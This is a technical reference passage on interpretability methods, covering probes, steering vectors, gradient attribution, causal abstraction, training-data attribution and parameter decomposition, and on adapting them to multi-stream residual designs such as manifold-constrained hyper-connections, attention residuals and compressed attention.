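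As with the lenses, a high score doesn't show that the network uses the information. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that probes detect correlations, not causal variables. An early layer still holds most of the input text in some form, so the probe, rather than the network, may be computing the property. One control is to train the same kind of probe on words with random labels. If it learns those too, part of the original score reflects the probe's capacity. Here too, testing whether the network uses the information requires an intervention, such as removing the direction w.

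Probes transfer easily between architectures because different mechanisms can produce the same probe result. Suppose a probe detects which name occurs twice in a sentence, with 95% accuracy in both GPT-2 small and a recurrent model. Both networks make the information available, but they may compute it in unrelated ways. Unlike the probe's accuracy, the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for indirect object identification explains how GPT-2 small finds and uses the repeated name, but that circuit cannot transfer to a network without attention heads.

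### Steering vectors

A common way to make a steering vector is to subtract one average activation from another:

v = mean(h with the property) − mean(h without it)

h′ = h + αv

Steering adds a vector αv to a model's activations, where v represents a property such as a polite tone and α sets the strength of the change. It needs a place where the added vector reaches later computation. The residual stream of a pre-norm transformer is one, since it carries αv forward to every later layer. In a design where the next operation multiplies the vector by a gate of 0.1, only a tenth of αv gets through. Researchers have found usable places in other designs, including Mamba and RWKV.

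Successful steering shows that the model responds to the direction, but not that it normally uses that direction to produce the behaviour, particularly if α is large enough to push the activation outside its usual range. Random vectors of the same length are a useful comparison, because any large enough disturbance may change the output.

### Gradients and relevance scores

Gradient attribution divides credit for an output among the inputs. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares the input x with a baseline x′ and averages the gradient along the straight line between them:

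IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here F is the output and α runs from 0 at the baseline x′ to 1 at the input x. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). EAP-IG applies the same averaging to connections inside a network.

The choice of baseline can change the result. For F = x_1 · x_2 at the input (2,3), x_1 and x_2 both score 3 with the baseline (0,0), but they score 1.5 and 4.5 with the baseline (1,0). The output is zero at both baselines and each pair of scores adds up to 6, so neither fact helps to choose between the baselines.

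The network must also be differentiable. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 has a gradient of zero on either side of the jump, so integrated gradients would assign its input a score of zero. A mixture-of-experts router can create such jumps when it switches experts. The researcher must choose the input units. In a language model these are usually token embeddings, and the line from the baseline passes through vectors that don't represent any token. The scores describe how the output changes along that line, but not how the network computed the output.

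Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues proposed in 2015, shares out the output score by working backwards through the layers. For a linear layer with inputs a_i, weights w_ij and outputs z_j = Σ_i a_i w_ij, the basic rule is

R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / z_j) · R_j

where R_j is the relevance already assigned to output j. Each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution, and the total stays the same. Implementations usually add a small number to z_j to avoid dividing by almost zero.

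Propagating relevance backward is less general than computing a gradient, because calculus fixes the derivative of any smooth operation, while a relevance rule is a design choice. Suppose a layer multiplies a gate of 0.5 by a value of 4, and the result, 2, has a relevance of 2. One rule splits the relevance equally, so the gate and the value each receive 1. Another treats the gate as a constant and assigns all the relevance to the value. Both rules preserve the total, but they pass different amounts to earlier layers.

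Attention creates the same problem because it multiplies weights by value vectors, and normalisation and gated memories create it too. Researchers have therefore written separate rules for transformers and for Mamba. On a new layer type, relevance propagation is undefined until someone supplies a rule, after which it counts as "adapted". Each new rule needs its own test, such as deleting the inputs with the highest scores and checking that the output changes more than it does after random deletions.

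### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction tests whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. The researcher writes the algorithm as a small causal model and maps each of its variables to some of the network's activations. An interchange intervention then tests one variable, Z:

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input.
2. In the base run, replace the activations mapped to Z with those from the source run.
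3. In the algorithm, keep the base input but set Z to its value on the source input.
4. Check whether the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

Suppose the proposed algorithm adds three numbers by computing S = a + b and then S + c. The base input is (1,2,3) and the source input is (4,5,6). Setting S to its source value, 9, in the base run gives a predicted answer of 12, which differs from the ordinary answers of 6 and 15. Activation patching on its own would only measure how far the model's answer moved. Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report how often the model's answer matches the algorithm's.

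The procedure needs no particular kind of layer, because the mapped activations can be neurons, a direction in a vector or part of a recurrent memory, but it does need a good mapping. If a researcher searches among mappings flexible enough to compute a + b themselves, a perfect score may reflect the mapping more than the network. If the mapping is simple and chosen in advance, a high score is good evidence that the algorithm predicts the network's responses on the tested inputs, though another algorithm might predict them equally well. A low score may only mean that the researcher mapped the variable to the wrong activations.

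### Training-data attribution

Training-data attribution estimates which training examples affected a prediction. With n training examples, influence functions approximate the change in the loss on a test example after removing training example z:

change ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradients are with respect to the weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. TracIn avoids H by adding up effects over saved checkpoints k from training:

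influence = Σ_k η_k · ∇L_k(test) · ∇L_k(z)

where η_k is the learning rate. If the two gradients at a checkpoint are (1,2) and (3,−1), their dot product is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step on z lowers the test loss by about 0.1.

Neither formula refers to layers, but H is far too large to compute for a language model. Common approximations handle one weight matrix at a time and need modification for networks that apply the same matrix repeatedly, such as looped transformers. A more common obstacle is access to the training data, which developers often keep private even when they release the weights. OLMoTrace, one of the methods that Barez and colleagues review, needs no gradients, but it still needs this data because it searches the training text for verbatim matches to a model's output. All these methods can connect a prediction to particular training examples, but they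 don't explain how the trained network computes it.

### Splitting the weights

Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks don't naturally divide into neurons, attention heads or layers. Parameter decomposition avoids choosing these units in advance by splitting the weights themselves. If θ is the list of all the network's weights, the aim is to write

θ = θ_1 + θ_2 + … + θ_C

so that each input needs only a few components, and removing the rest leaves the output unchanged. The components must also be simple, or the whole network would qualify as a single component.

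*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first algorithm, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), and tested it on three toy models. APD used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered on an input, kept the k most important, and trained their sum to reproduce the network's output. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) criticised APD as impractical because each component took up as much memory as the whole network, gradients often misjudged importance, and researchers had to guess k in advance.

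Their replacement, SPD, splits each weight matrix into simpler matrices called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Subcomponent c takes the dot product of the incoming activation with v_c, and outputs that amount of u_c. The number of subcomponents can exceed the number of rows or columns in W. A small trained network estimates each one's causal importance g_c, between 0 and 1, on the current input. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask:

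m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) · r_c

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 stays intact, while one with importance 0 can end up anywhere between fully present and absent. Training rewards the masked network for matching the original output, keeping importances low and making the subcomponents add up to W.

Random masks detect errors that removing every unimportant part at once would miss. Suppose two subcomponents add 5 and −5 to the same logit. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing either one alone moves it by 5, so both should count as important.

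In a toy model that stores five features in a two-dimensional vector, SPD used five of its 20 available subcomponents, and these matched the five true directions almost perfectly. Another toy model computed 100 functions with 50 neurons. SPD split that model's first MLP matrix into 100 subcomponents, one for each function. Each subcomponent connected to several neurons, so single neurons would have been the wrong units for this model.

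Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey also inserted an identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, into the five-feature model. SPD decomposed it into two subcomponents that together make up the whole matrix. A commenter on the LessWrong post for *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* objected that, for a single matrix, the method can only find an exact basis or return the entire linear map. The dispute is about what counts as a mechanism. A sparse dictionary could describe the same activations with five features, but Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey see one operation that applies to all five and consider it an error to split it further.

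### From toy models to a language model

SPD needed a change to handle text because, as Christensen and Smith (2025) pointed out in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, it estimated importance from one position at a time. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", it would give both uses of "bank" the same importance if their vectors were the same, although the second probably matters more at "manager". Christensen and Smith added a small attention network to the importance estimator. The formula for splitting a matrix stayed the same, but the change suggests that networks that move information differently may need different estimators.

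The modified method recovered the expected two steps in a toy induction model. The researchers also applied it to GPT-2 small on two sentences, about the sports of Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods. Suppressing a few subcomponents in the first MLP made the correct sport much less likely. The experiment is too small to show that the method can decompose GPT-2 as a whole. They also warn that with so little data, training can use spare subcomponents to build new computations.

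*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) decomposes all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. Its method, VPD, adds masks that an optimiser chooses to cause as much damage as possible without reducing any subcomponent below its estimated importance. This helps to rule out decompositions that memorise the training data. Such a decomposition could assign a separate component to each training example, mark only that component as important for that example, and reproduce every output without describing the network. It fails once the masks can switch on the other components, which interfere with the output.

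About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and an average token position needed 205 of them. Some worked across several attention heads. For example, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together directed attention to recent tokens, and removing their interaction eliminated that attention in every head where it had been moderate or strong. An analysis that treated each head as a unit would have split this mechanism across several heads.

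With every subcomponent present, the model's prediction loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. Scaling each subcomponent by its estimated importance raised the loss to 2.99, which the original model had reached after 9.4% of its training compute. Masks optimised for 20 steps to damage the output gave a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original output, but 320 steps raised it to 40.2. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can therefore change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that complete robustness is desirable, but they don't know how much is needed to combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole model.

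VPD needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same accuracy when each method used its standard training objective, but this clear advantage disappeared when the objectives matched. VPD identifies the weights that an output needs, but it doesn't explain how those weights interact at the network's non-linear functions.

### Larger models in 2026

VPD's inventors called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" when they announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* on the Alignment Forum. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai provide evidence against this in *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026). They decomposed one weight matrix from each of three pretrained models. They then showed a language model four texts that activated the same subcomponent and one that activated another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. The table gives the language model's accuracy;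 random guessing would score 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD (their method) | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder, treated as a parameter decomposition | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

VPD stayed near chance on the two larger models even after the researchers ignored weak importances. In a similar test on their own small model, Bushnaq and colleagues had found that this kind of filtering made VPD competitive with transcoders. The new comparison comes from the developers of a rival method and covers single matrices, so it doesn't prove that VPD cannot scale.

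ASPD trains subcomponents to reproduce the original matrix's output directly, whereas VPD evaluates them by the model's final output. A sparse encoder, which reads the residual stream in these experiments, determines which subcomponents are active, so each subcomponent corresponds to one activation feature. But ASPD's training objective does not require the subcomponents to add up to the original matrix or to withstand arbitrary ablations. ASPD therefore scales to larger models partly by bringing back an activation dictionary and dropping requirements that were central to SPD and VPD.

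The results can still guide edits. On the Qwen matrix, removing the subcomponents most closely linked to one feature had an effect 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as removing random ones, compared with 0.9 times for VPD. Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and recovered several known roles in the circuit for indirect object identification. Some subcomponents were coarser than the roles they were meant to explain. For example, one responded to tokens after any name, not only after "John".

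Bushnaq and colleagues state that parameter decomposition can readily be applied to any architecture. The formula works for any weight matrix, but the experiments so far have used toy networks and standard transformers. The method also requires different inputs to depend on different parts of the weights, because otherwise every part would be important for every input. Researchers must group the subcomponents afterwards to describe a mechanism that spans several matrices. VPD's grouping procedure compares importances only at the same token position, so it can miss an induction mechanism whose query and key subcomponents act at different positions.

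## What happens when there is no single additive stream?

Many of the methods described so far, from the logit lens to attribution graphs, rely on the residual stream being a plain sum of layer outputs. Hyper-connections, as in DeepSeek-V4, replace that sum with several mixed streams, and attention residuals, as in Kimi K3, replace it with weighted mixtures of earlier outputs. Both designs still combine outputs linearly once the mixing weights are fixed, so researchers can adapt most methods by recording those weights during the run.

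### How hyper-connections work

Zhu and colleagues introduced hyper-connections (HC) in 2024. The network keeps n residual vectors for each token, usually four, which all start as copies of the token's embedding. Let X_l be the matrix with these vectors as its rows. A block then performs the update

X_(l+1) = H_res X_l + H_postᵀ F_l(H_pre X_l)

H_pre holds n reading weights, which combine the streams into one vector of ordinary width, so the attention or MLP block F_l needs no redesign. H_post holds n writing weights, which set how much of the block's output goes into each stream. The n × n matrix H_res replaces each stream with a mixture of all the streams. Each block has its own H_pre, H_post and H_res, which the network computes partly from the current streams, so they vary from token to token.

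Applying the update through all L blocks gives

X_L = P_0 X_0 + Σ_l P_(l+1) H_post,lᵀ F_l(H_pre,l X_l)

where P_k is the product of the mixing matrices of blocks k to L−1, and P_L is the identity. The result is still a sum of block outputs, but each output passes through every later mixer on its way to the end.

*mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that these products amplified signals by a factor of up to about 3,000 in a model with 27 billion parameters, and training became unstable. The paper's remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), forces H_res to be doubly stochastic, meaning that it has no negative entries and each row and column sums to 1. A product of such matrices is also doubly stochastic, so mixing can average the streams but cannot amplify them. mHC also keeps the reading weights between 0 and 1 and the writing weights between 0 and 2. With these constraints,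 the 27-billion-parameter model trained stably and reached a loss 0.021 lower than a model with ordinary residual connections.

### A shortcut if the model sums its streams

The derivation that follows is this reference's own. Suppose the network adds up its final streams and passes the total to the final normalisation and unembedding. Let s_l be the sum of the streams before block l. Each column of H_res sums to 1, so mixing moves content between streams without changing their total, and

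s_(l+1) = s_l + w_l F_l(H_pre,l X_l)

where w_l is the sum of the block's n writing weights. Over the whole network this gives

s_L = s_0 + Σ_l w_l F_l(H_pre,l X_l)

The mixers cancel, so a block's direct contribution to the final vector is its output times w_l, the sum of its writing weights. Direct logit attribution therefore needs one extra factor per block and token. With four streams, w_l can range from 0 to 8, so two blocks with equally large outputs may contribute very different amounts.

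In practice the cancellation is approximate. The network makes H_res nearly doubly stochastic by rescaling its columns and then its rows, 20 times. Because the rows are rescaled last, small errors remain in the column sums, which the derivation depends on. Xie and colleagues report that a column sum of the combined mixers reached about 1.6 in their 27-billion-parameter model. In that worst case, whatever one stream held would count 1.6 times as much in the final sum as the shortcut predicts. Multiplying by the recorded matrices instead of using the shortcut avoids this error.

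The shortcut also depends on how the model combines its streams at the end. The mHC equations in *DeepSeek-V4* cover each layer's reading, mixing and writing, but not the step that turns the final streams into a single vector. An analyst should take that step from the model's code rather than assume a plain sum. Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, added mHC to ModernBERT, a text encoder, and trained it for document search. In one version, both output heads read the average of all the streams. The shortcut still works there because an average is a sum divided by n. In another version, each head read only half of the streams, and the shortcut fails because the other half has a weight of zero.

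If the model combines its final streams with unequal weights r, the mixers no longer cancel. The contribution of block l becomes

c_l · F_l(H_pre,l X_l), with c_l = r P_(l+1) H_post,lᵀ

Here c_l is still a single number for each block and token, so direct logit attribution remains exact for the recorded run, provided the analyst keeps every mixer after block l. If the model computes r from the final streams, the analyst must also hold r fixed, as with the normalisation scale.

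### A two-stream example

The earlier two-token network can illustrate this if we measure B's margin over A before normalisation. Both streams start at (1,0). Layer 1 writes (0,2) into stream 1 with a weight of 1 and into stream 2 with a weight of 0.5. The next mixer has 0.75 on its diagonal and 0.25 elsewhere, and layer 2 writes nothing.

| Stage | Stream 1 | Margin | Stream 2 | Margin | Sum | Margin |
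|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1,0) | −1 | (1,0) | −1 | (2,0) | −2 |
| Layer 1 has written | (1,2) | 1 | (1,1) | 0 | (2,3) | 1 |
| The mixer has run | (1,1.75) | 0.75 | (1,1.25) | 0.25 | (2,3) | 1 |

The sum stays at (2,3), which is two copies of the embedding plus 1.5 times (0,2), as the shortcut predicts. But the margins in the separate streams move from 1 and 0 to 0.75 and 0.25 without any layer computing anything. A researcher who applied the logit lens to stream 1 alone would probably conclude that layer 2 had lowered B.

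Now suppose the model combines the streams with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. In this case, mixing does change the output, lowering the margin from 0.8 to 0.65. Layer 1's coefficient falls from 0.9 to 0.825, so the layer's contribution to the margin falls from 1.8 to 1.65.

The same arithmetic describes connections inside the network. A later block reads the streams with its own weights, so an earlier block's output reaches it multiplied by

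c(k→l) = H_pre,l · (mixers of blocks k+1 to l−1) · H_post,kᵀ

To patch that one connection, a researcher subtracts c(k→l) times the sender's clean output from the receiver's input and adds c(k→l) times the corrupted output. In an ordinary transformer, this coefficient is always 1. Because this network computes the receiver's reading weights from the streams, the researcher must also decide whether to let those weights change in response to the patch, and should report that choice with the result.

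Transcoder connections need the same coefficient, so a researcher can no longer find their strength from the weights alone. In mHC, all the reading, mixing and writing weights are non-negative, so c(k→l) cannot reverse the sign of a connection. It also multiplies every feature in block k equally, so the ranking of those features by their influence on a feature in block l stays the same. Comparing features from different blocks requires the recorded coefficients. In the original, unconstrained hyper-connections, the reading, mixing and writing weights can be negative, so the sign of a connection is also uncertain.

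### Which streams does a trained model use?

The formulas allow four streams to do four different jobs or to hold four near-copies. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained an mHC model with 781 million parameters and tested how far its four streams could replace each other. They ran the model normally and saved its streams and mixing weights. With the mixing weights frozen, they set two streams at one layer to zero and measured the KL divergence from the original output. They then restored one of the two and computed

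recovery = 1 − KL(one stream missing) / KL(both missing)

Averaged over layers, restoring stream 0 while stream 2 was missing recovered 81% of the divergence, and the reverse recovered 75%. Peng and colleagues infer that these two streams are redundant. The gap was wider for streams 1 and 3, where restoring stream 3 recovered 82% but restoring stream 1 recovered only 67%. The streams' contents were fairly similar by a standard measure, so similarity alone did not predict how much each stream mattered.

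The high recovery percentages are weaker evidence of redundancy than they seem. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. If two streams each shift the logits equally in the same direction, removing both causes four times the divergence of removing one. Restoring either would give 75% recovery, even though neither duplicates the other. The changes in this experiment were not always small, so the calculation is only a guide, but it gives another possible explanation for a high recovery score. Freezing the mixing weights also prevents any rerouting that would normally follow the loss of a stream.

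Peng and colleagues also used activation patching. They replaced one word of a prompt and measured how the output changed when they transferred a single stream at a single layer. Streams 0 and 2 had the largest effects, and stream 2's effect stayed strong into the middle layers. They could not use the usual measure, the probability of a correct fact, because the model passed the knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts.

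Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, found that small GPT-style models with mHC-lite, which builds the doubly stochastic mixers with less computation, used their four streams much less evenly. One stream supplied most of each block's input and received most of its output, and its vectors grew much longer than the others'. They also trained crosscoders to reconstruct the four streams at every second layer, and assigned each feature to the stream in which its output vector was longest. Stream 3 held most of the features in the earliest layers, and stream 2 held most of them from layer 4 onwards.

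The crosscoder result agrees with the other measurements but isn't fully independent of them. Longer vectors need longer output directions to reconstruct them, so assigning features by the length of their output directions will tend to place them in the stream with the longest vectors, unless the researcher first rescales the streams to a common size.

In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and 43 layers. They measured how widely each block spreads its reading and writing across the streams, using the effective number of streams, 1/Σp_i², where p_i is stream i's share of the weight. This number is 4 when the shares are equal and 1 when one stream has all the weight. It averaged 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing, so a typical block relied on about two streams.

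The stream that blocks mainly read from changed with depth. It was stream 0 or 1 at 32 of the 44 blocks in layers 0–21, and stream 2 or 3 at 36 of the 42 blocks in layers 22–42. Overall, 38% of blocks wrote mainly to a different stream from the one they mainly read. The streams' contents also differed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.40 between streams after the first layer.

Zhao and colleagues then altered the trained model without retraining it. The table gives its perplexity on web text, a measure of prediction error.

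| Change | Perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.16 | |
| No mixing in layers 22–42 | 11.37 | 1.9% |
| No mixing in layers 0–21 | 15.78 | 41.4% |
| Average mixing matrices in layers 0–21 | 11.18 | 0.2% |
| Only the three largest writing weights | 11.46 | 2.7% |
| Only the two largest writing weights | 12.72 | 14.0% |

"No mixing" means the researchers replaced H_res with the identity matrix. Late in this model each stream mostly keeps its own contents, so the drift in the two-stream example would be small there, but it could be substantial in the early layers. The result for average matrices suggests that an analyst could describe the early layers almost as well with one fixed mixer per block as with a separate mixer for every token. Zhao and colleagues did not try the same replacement for the reading and writing weights.

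An analyst can't ignore the other two streams just because the effective count is two. Keeping only the two largest writing weights cut the model's score on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, from 96% to 58%.

### Why the studies disagree about a dominant stream

Alimaskina and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both found that single blocks concentrate on few streams and that mixing fades after the early layers, but they disagree about whether the same stream remains dominant through most of the network. Zhao and colleagues suggest model size and training as possible reasons but test neither. They report that the small models have 120 and 360 million parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also trained on far more text and has differently designed attention and MLP blocks, so comparing these models cannot isolate one cause.

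Alimaskina and colleagues propose that a feedback loop makes one stream dominant. All the streams begin as identical copies, and one gains a small lead by chance. Blocks write to it more, which makes its vectors longer, so later blocks read more from it and it receives more of the training signal. When the researchers gave each stream slightly different learned scales at the start, the imbalance shrank and perplexity fell from 26.22 to 25.65 in the medium-sized model, which supports the idea that the starting point matters. But starting with identical streams is not enough to cause the imbalance, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash also starts that way and has no single dominant stream.

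The training objective can matter too. In the document-search models that Agarwal and colleagues trained, the streams stayed highly similar when both output heads read all of them, but when each head read its own streams, the two groups diverged in the last layers. The architecture therefore doesn't determine a stream's role, so researchers need to measure it in each trained model.

A network can learn to do without mixing. Alimaskina and colleagues fixed five-sixths of the mixers at the identity during training, so the rest of the network could adapt, and the medium-sized model's perplexity on its main validation text improved slightly, from 26.22 to 25.93. Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*. They attached four streams to a frozen OLMo-2 model and trained only the new connections,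 and test loss was lower with fixed identity mixers (1.33) than with learned ones (1.35). Zhao and colleagues' results appear to disagree, but they removed mixers from a finished model that had learned to depend on them. An analyst of DeepSeek-V4-Flash still has to account for the early mixers.

Some designs remove the mixers. According to Zhao and colleagues, Tencent's Hy4-preview keeps four streams with identity mixing. Each stream is then a weighted sum of block outputs and changes only when a block writes to it.

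### Attention residuals

*Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) treats residual designs as ways to store and retrieve information across layers. An ordinary transformer stores one running sum, and mHC stores a fixed number of mixed streams. Attention residuals store every earlier output separately, so the number of stored outputs grows with depth.

Let o_0 be the token's embedding and o_i the output of block i. As Su (2026), in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, sets out, block t reads the mixture

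h_t = Σ_(i<t) α_(t,i) o_i

where the weights α_(t,i) are a softmax over the scores q_t · RMSNorm(o_i). The vector q_t is a learned query that is the same on every input, but the weights still vary between tokens because the outputs do. These depth weights choose among layers at one token position, whereas ordinary attention weights choose among positions. After the last block, one more read of the same kind produces the vector for the unembedding.

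Storing every output takes a lot of memory, so the block version adds up the outputs of each group of consecutive layers and treats the total as one source. (We say "group" here because "block" already means one attention or MLP unit.) Su reports that Kimi K3 divides its 93 layers into eight groups, so each read has at most nine sources to draw on, including the embedding. Inside an unfinished group, the model keeps a partial sum, which resets to zero at the start of the next group.

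Direct logit attribution survives with the depth weights fixed:

logit_j = Σ_i α_i u_j · (g ⊙ o_i) / s

Here α_i is the final read's weight for source i, and the other symbols are defined as before. In the block version, every output in a group shares the group's weight. An analyst who used equal weights could be badly wrong. In Su's 0.5-billion-parameter model with eight groups, the effective number of sources in the final read was 3.6 out of nine.

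Published accounts disagree about what the sources are. *Delta Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) describes them as cumulative states, each containing all earlier outputs, while Su and González-Martínez et al. describe them as separate outputs or group sums. Luo and colleagues write that the original code was not public, so they built their own version. Their finding that the largest weight fell to about 0.2 in deep layers may therefore not apply to K3. The distinction also affects attribution, because with cumulative sources a block's output is present in every later source and its coefficient is the sum of those sources' weights.

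### No unique state after a layer

In a model with attention residuals, "the state after layer l" could mean the plain sum of the outputs so far, the mixture that the next block reads, or the mixture that the final read would make from the same sources. These states can favor different answers. Suppose the embedding is (1,0) and layer 1 outputs (0,2). If layer 2 reads them with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, its input is (0.8, 0.4), and A leads. Suppose the final read then gives the embedding, layer 1 and layer 2 weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If its softmax covered only the first two sources, their weights would be 0.4 and 0.6, and the mixture would be (0.4, 1.2), with B leading.

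For the logit lens, the last of these mixtures is the right one to decode. A softmax keeps the ratios between existing weights when another option is added, so the final vector is the restricted mixture times a positive number, plus the weighted later outputs. In the example, (0.7, 1.1) equals 0.5 × (0.4, 1.2) + 0.5 × (1, 1). The final normalisation removes an overall scale, so the later layers only add to the decoded vector, as in an ordinary residual stream. In the block version, this holds exactly only at the end of a group, because further outputs change an unfinished group's sum and its score. This argument, again this reference's own, follows from the formula but still needs to be tested on a trained model.

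The model never computes the decoded vector during the run, because no intermediate block reads with the final query, so a researcher cannot patch it. To replace everything the later layers can use, the researcher must replace every earlier source.

Patching a source's value can also change its weight. Suppose the final read gives the embedding (1,0) a weight of 0.25 and the output (0,2) a weight of 0.75, so B leads by 1.25. A patch replaces (0,2) with (1,2). If the weights stay fixed, the mixture becomes (1, 1.5), and B still leads by 0.5. But if the new output scores lower and the weights become 0.8 and 0.2, the mixture is (1, 0.4), and A leads by 0.6. The first result includes only the effect of the new content, while the second also includes the effect of the new weights. Su separates the gradient for a source into the same two parts.

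When a source's output is set to zero, the source stays in the softmax with a score of zero. That score may be higher than those of other sources, so the zeroed source can take up much of the weight while contributing nothing. Removing the source from the softmax instead redistributes its weight among the others. The two kinds of ablation can give different results, so a paper should state which one it used.

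Luo and colleagues propose a variant that avoids much of this trouble by keeping the ordinary residual stream and adding the weighted mixture only to each block's input. The stream remains a plain sum, so it again provides a single state to decode, although path patching must still account for the extra connections.

### Grades without a single additive stream

Peng and colleagues write that most interpretability techniques assume a single residual stream and so do not transfer directly. Judging by the formulas, many would need only recorded weights or a new choice of vector to work. Most of the grades below are based on those formulas, because the experiments described here on trained multi-stream models cover only patching, ablation and crosscoders.

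| Method family | mHC | Attention residuals | What the researcher must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Adapted | Adapted | Decode the output's own combination of streams or sources |
| Logit lens on one stream or one block's input | Unjustified | Unjustified | |
| Tuned and Jacobian lenses | Adapted | Adapted | Choose which streams or sources to map |
| Direct logit attribution | Adapted | Adapted | Multiply each output by its coefficient |
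| Attention maps within a layer | Unchanged | Unchanged | |
| Ablating or patching a component, total effect | Unchanged | Unchanged | |
| Patching the whole state | Adapted | Adapted | Replace all streams or all earlier sources |
| Path patching and circuit discovery | Adapted | Adapted | Scale each connection and say which weights are frozen |
| Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders | Unchanged | Unchanged | |
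| Transcoders as substitutes for a layer | Unchanged | Unchanged | |
| Transcoder connections and attribution graphs | Adapted | Adapted | Include the coefficients and hold them fixed |
| Linear probes and causal abstraction | Unchanged | Unchanged | |
| Steering vectors | Adapted | Adapted | Choose where to add the vector |
| Integrated gradients and training-data attribution | Unchanged | Unchanged | |
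| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Adapted | Adapted | Add a rule for the mixing or depth weights |
| Parameter decomposition | Unchanged | Unchanged | |

The simplest way to steer an mHC model is to add the same vector to every stream. Because the rows of each mixer sum to 1, later mixing leaves this vector unchanged, though each block still scales it by the sum of that block's reading weights. A vector added to only one stream spreads into the others. With attention residuals, adding a vector to one block's input affects later blocks only through that block's output. Adding it to a stored source makes it available to every later block, but also changes the source's score.

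Attribution graphs explain less even after the adaptation, because the researcher must hold fixed the weights that select streams or earlier layers as well as the attention weights. If a prompt changes the answer by making a late block read a different source, the graph will show the new source's contribution but not why the block switched to it.

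## What happens when attention is compressed or replaced by a recurrent state?

Compressed attention and recurrent layers change how a model passes information between token positions, whereas hyper-connections and attention residuals change how it passes information from layer to layer at one position. A model with compressed attention still computes attention weights, but one weight can cover many tokens. A recurrent layer updates a fixed-size memory at each token and produces its output from that memory, without computing attention weights.

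### Attention weights on groups of tokens

*DeepSeek-V4* describes two kinds of compressed attention, which alternate through most of the model's layers. Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA) stores one entry for every four tokens, and Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA) stores one for every 128. Each entry serves as both key and value. The table gives the settings for the smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

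| Part of the attention | Tokens behind one weight | What a query can read |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window (every layer) | 1 | The 128 most recent tokens |
| CSA | 8 | 512 selected entries |
| HCA | 128 | All earlier entries |

A CSA entry is a weighted average of vectors from eight tokens, four from its own group and four from the preceding group. Each of the entry's 512 coordinates has its own weights. With a context of one million tokens, a CSA layer stores 250,000 entries and an HCA layer about 7,800.

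When a layer compresses groups of tokens before attention, its attention map has one column for each group. A weight of 0.3 shows that the head read the group, but not which of its tokens mattered. The head can't pick out a single token by changing its query, because the model mixes the group's tokens before the head reads them.

The mixture can still be split into a contribution from each token. Suppose an entry pools two tokens with vectors (1,2) and (3,1). The averaging weights are 0.9 and 0.1 for the first coordinate and 0.1 and 0.9 for the second, so the entry is (1.2, 1.1). A head that gives this entry an attention weight of 0.5 receives (0.6, 0.55), of which (0.45, 0.1) comes from the first token and (0.15, 0.45) from the second. The first token supplies most of one coordinate and the second token most of the other, so no single number describes each token's share.

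In a real CSA layer, a token in group i contributes this vector to the head's output, before the output projection:

a(t,i) · S_a ⊙ C_a + a(t,i+1) · S_b ⊙ C_b

C_a and C_b are the token's two vectors, S_a and S_b are their recorded averaging weights, and a(t,i) is the head's weight for entry i. The analyst must also hold fixed the normalisation that the model applies to each entry. A token 50 positions back can reach the query directly through the sliding window, through its own group's entry and through the next group's entry, so the analyst has to add up all three contributions.

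Before attention runs in a CSA layer, a separate scoring step called the indexer selects the entries that each query may read. All other entries get a weight of exactly zero. If a head gives a passage no weight, the reason may be the indexer's scores, which the attention map doesn't contain. A patch can also change which entries are selected, and gradients don't reflect that change.

DeepSeek-V4 adds a learned term to the softmax's denominator, which makes the attention maps easier to read. A head's weights can sum to almost zero, so a head with nothing relevant to read doesn't need an attention sink.

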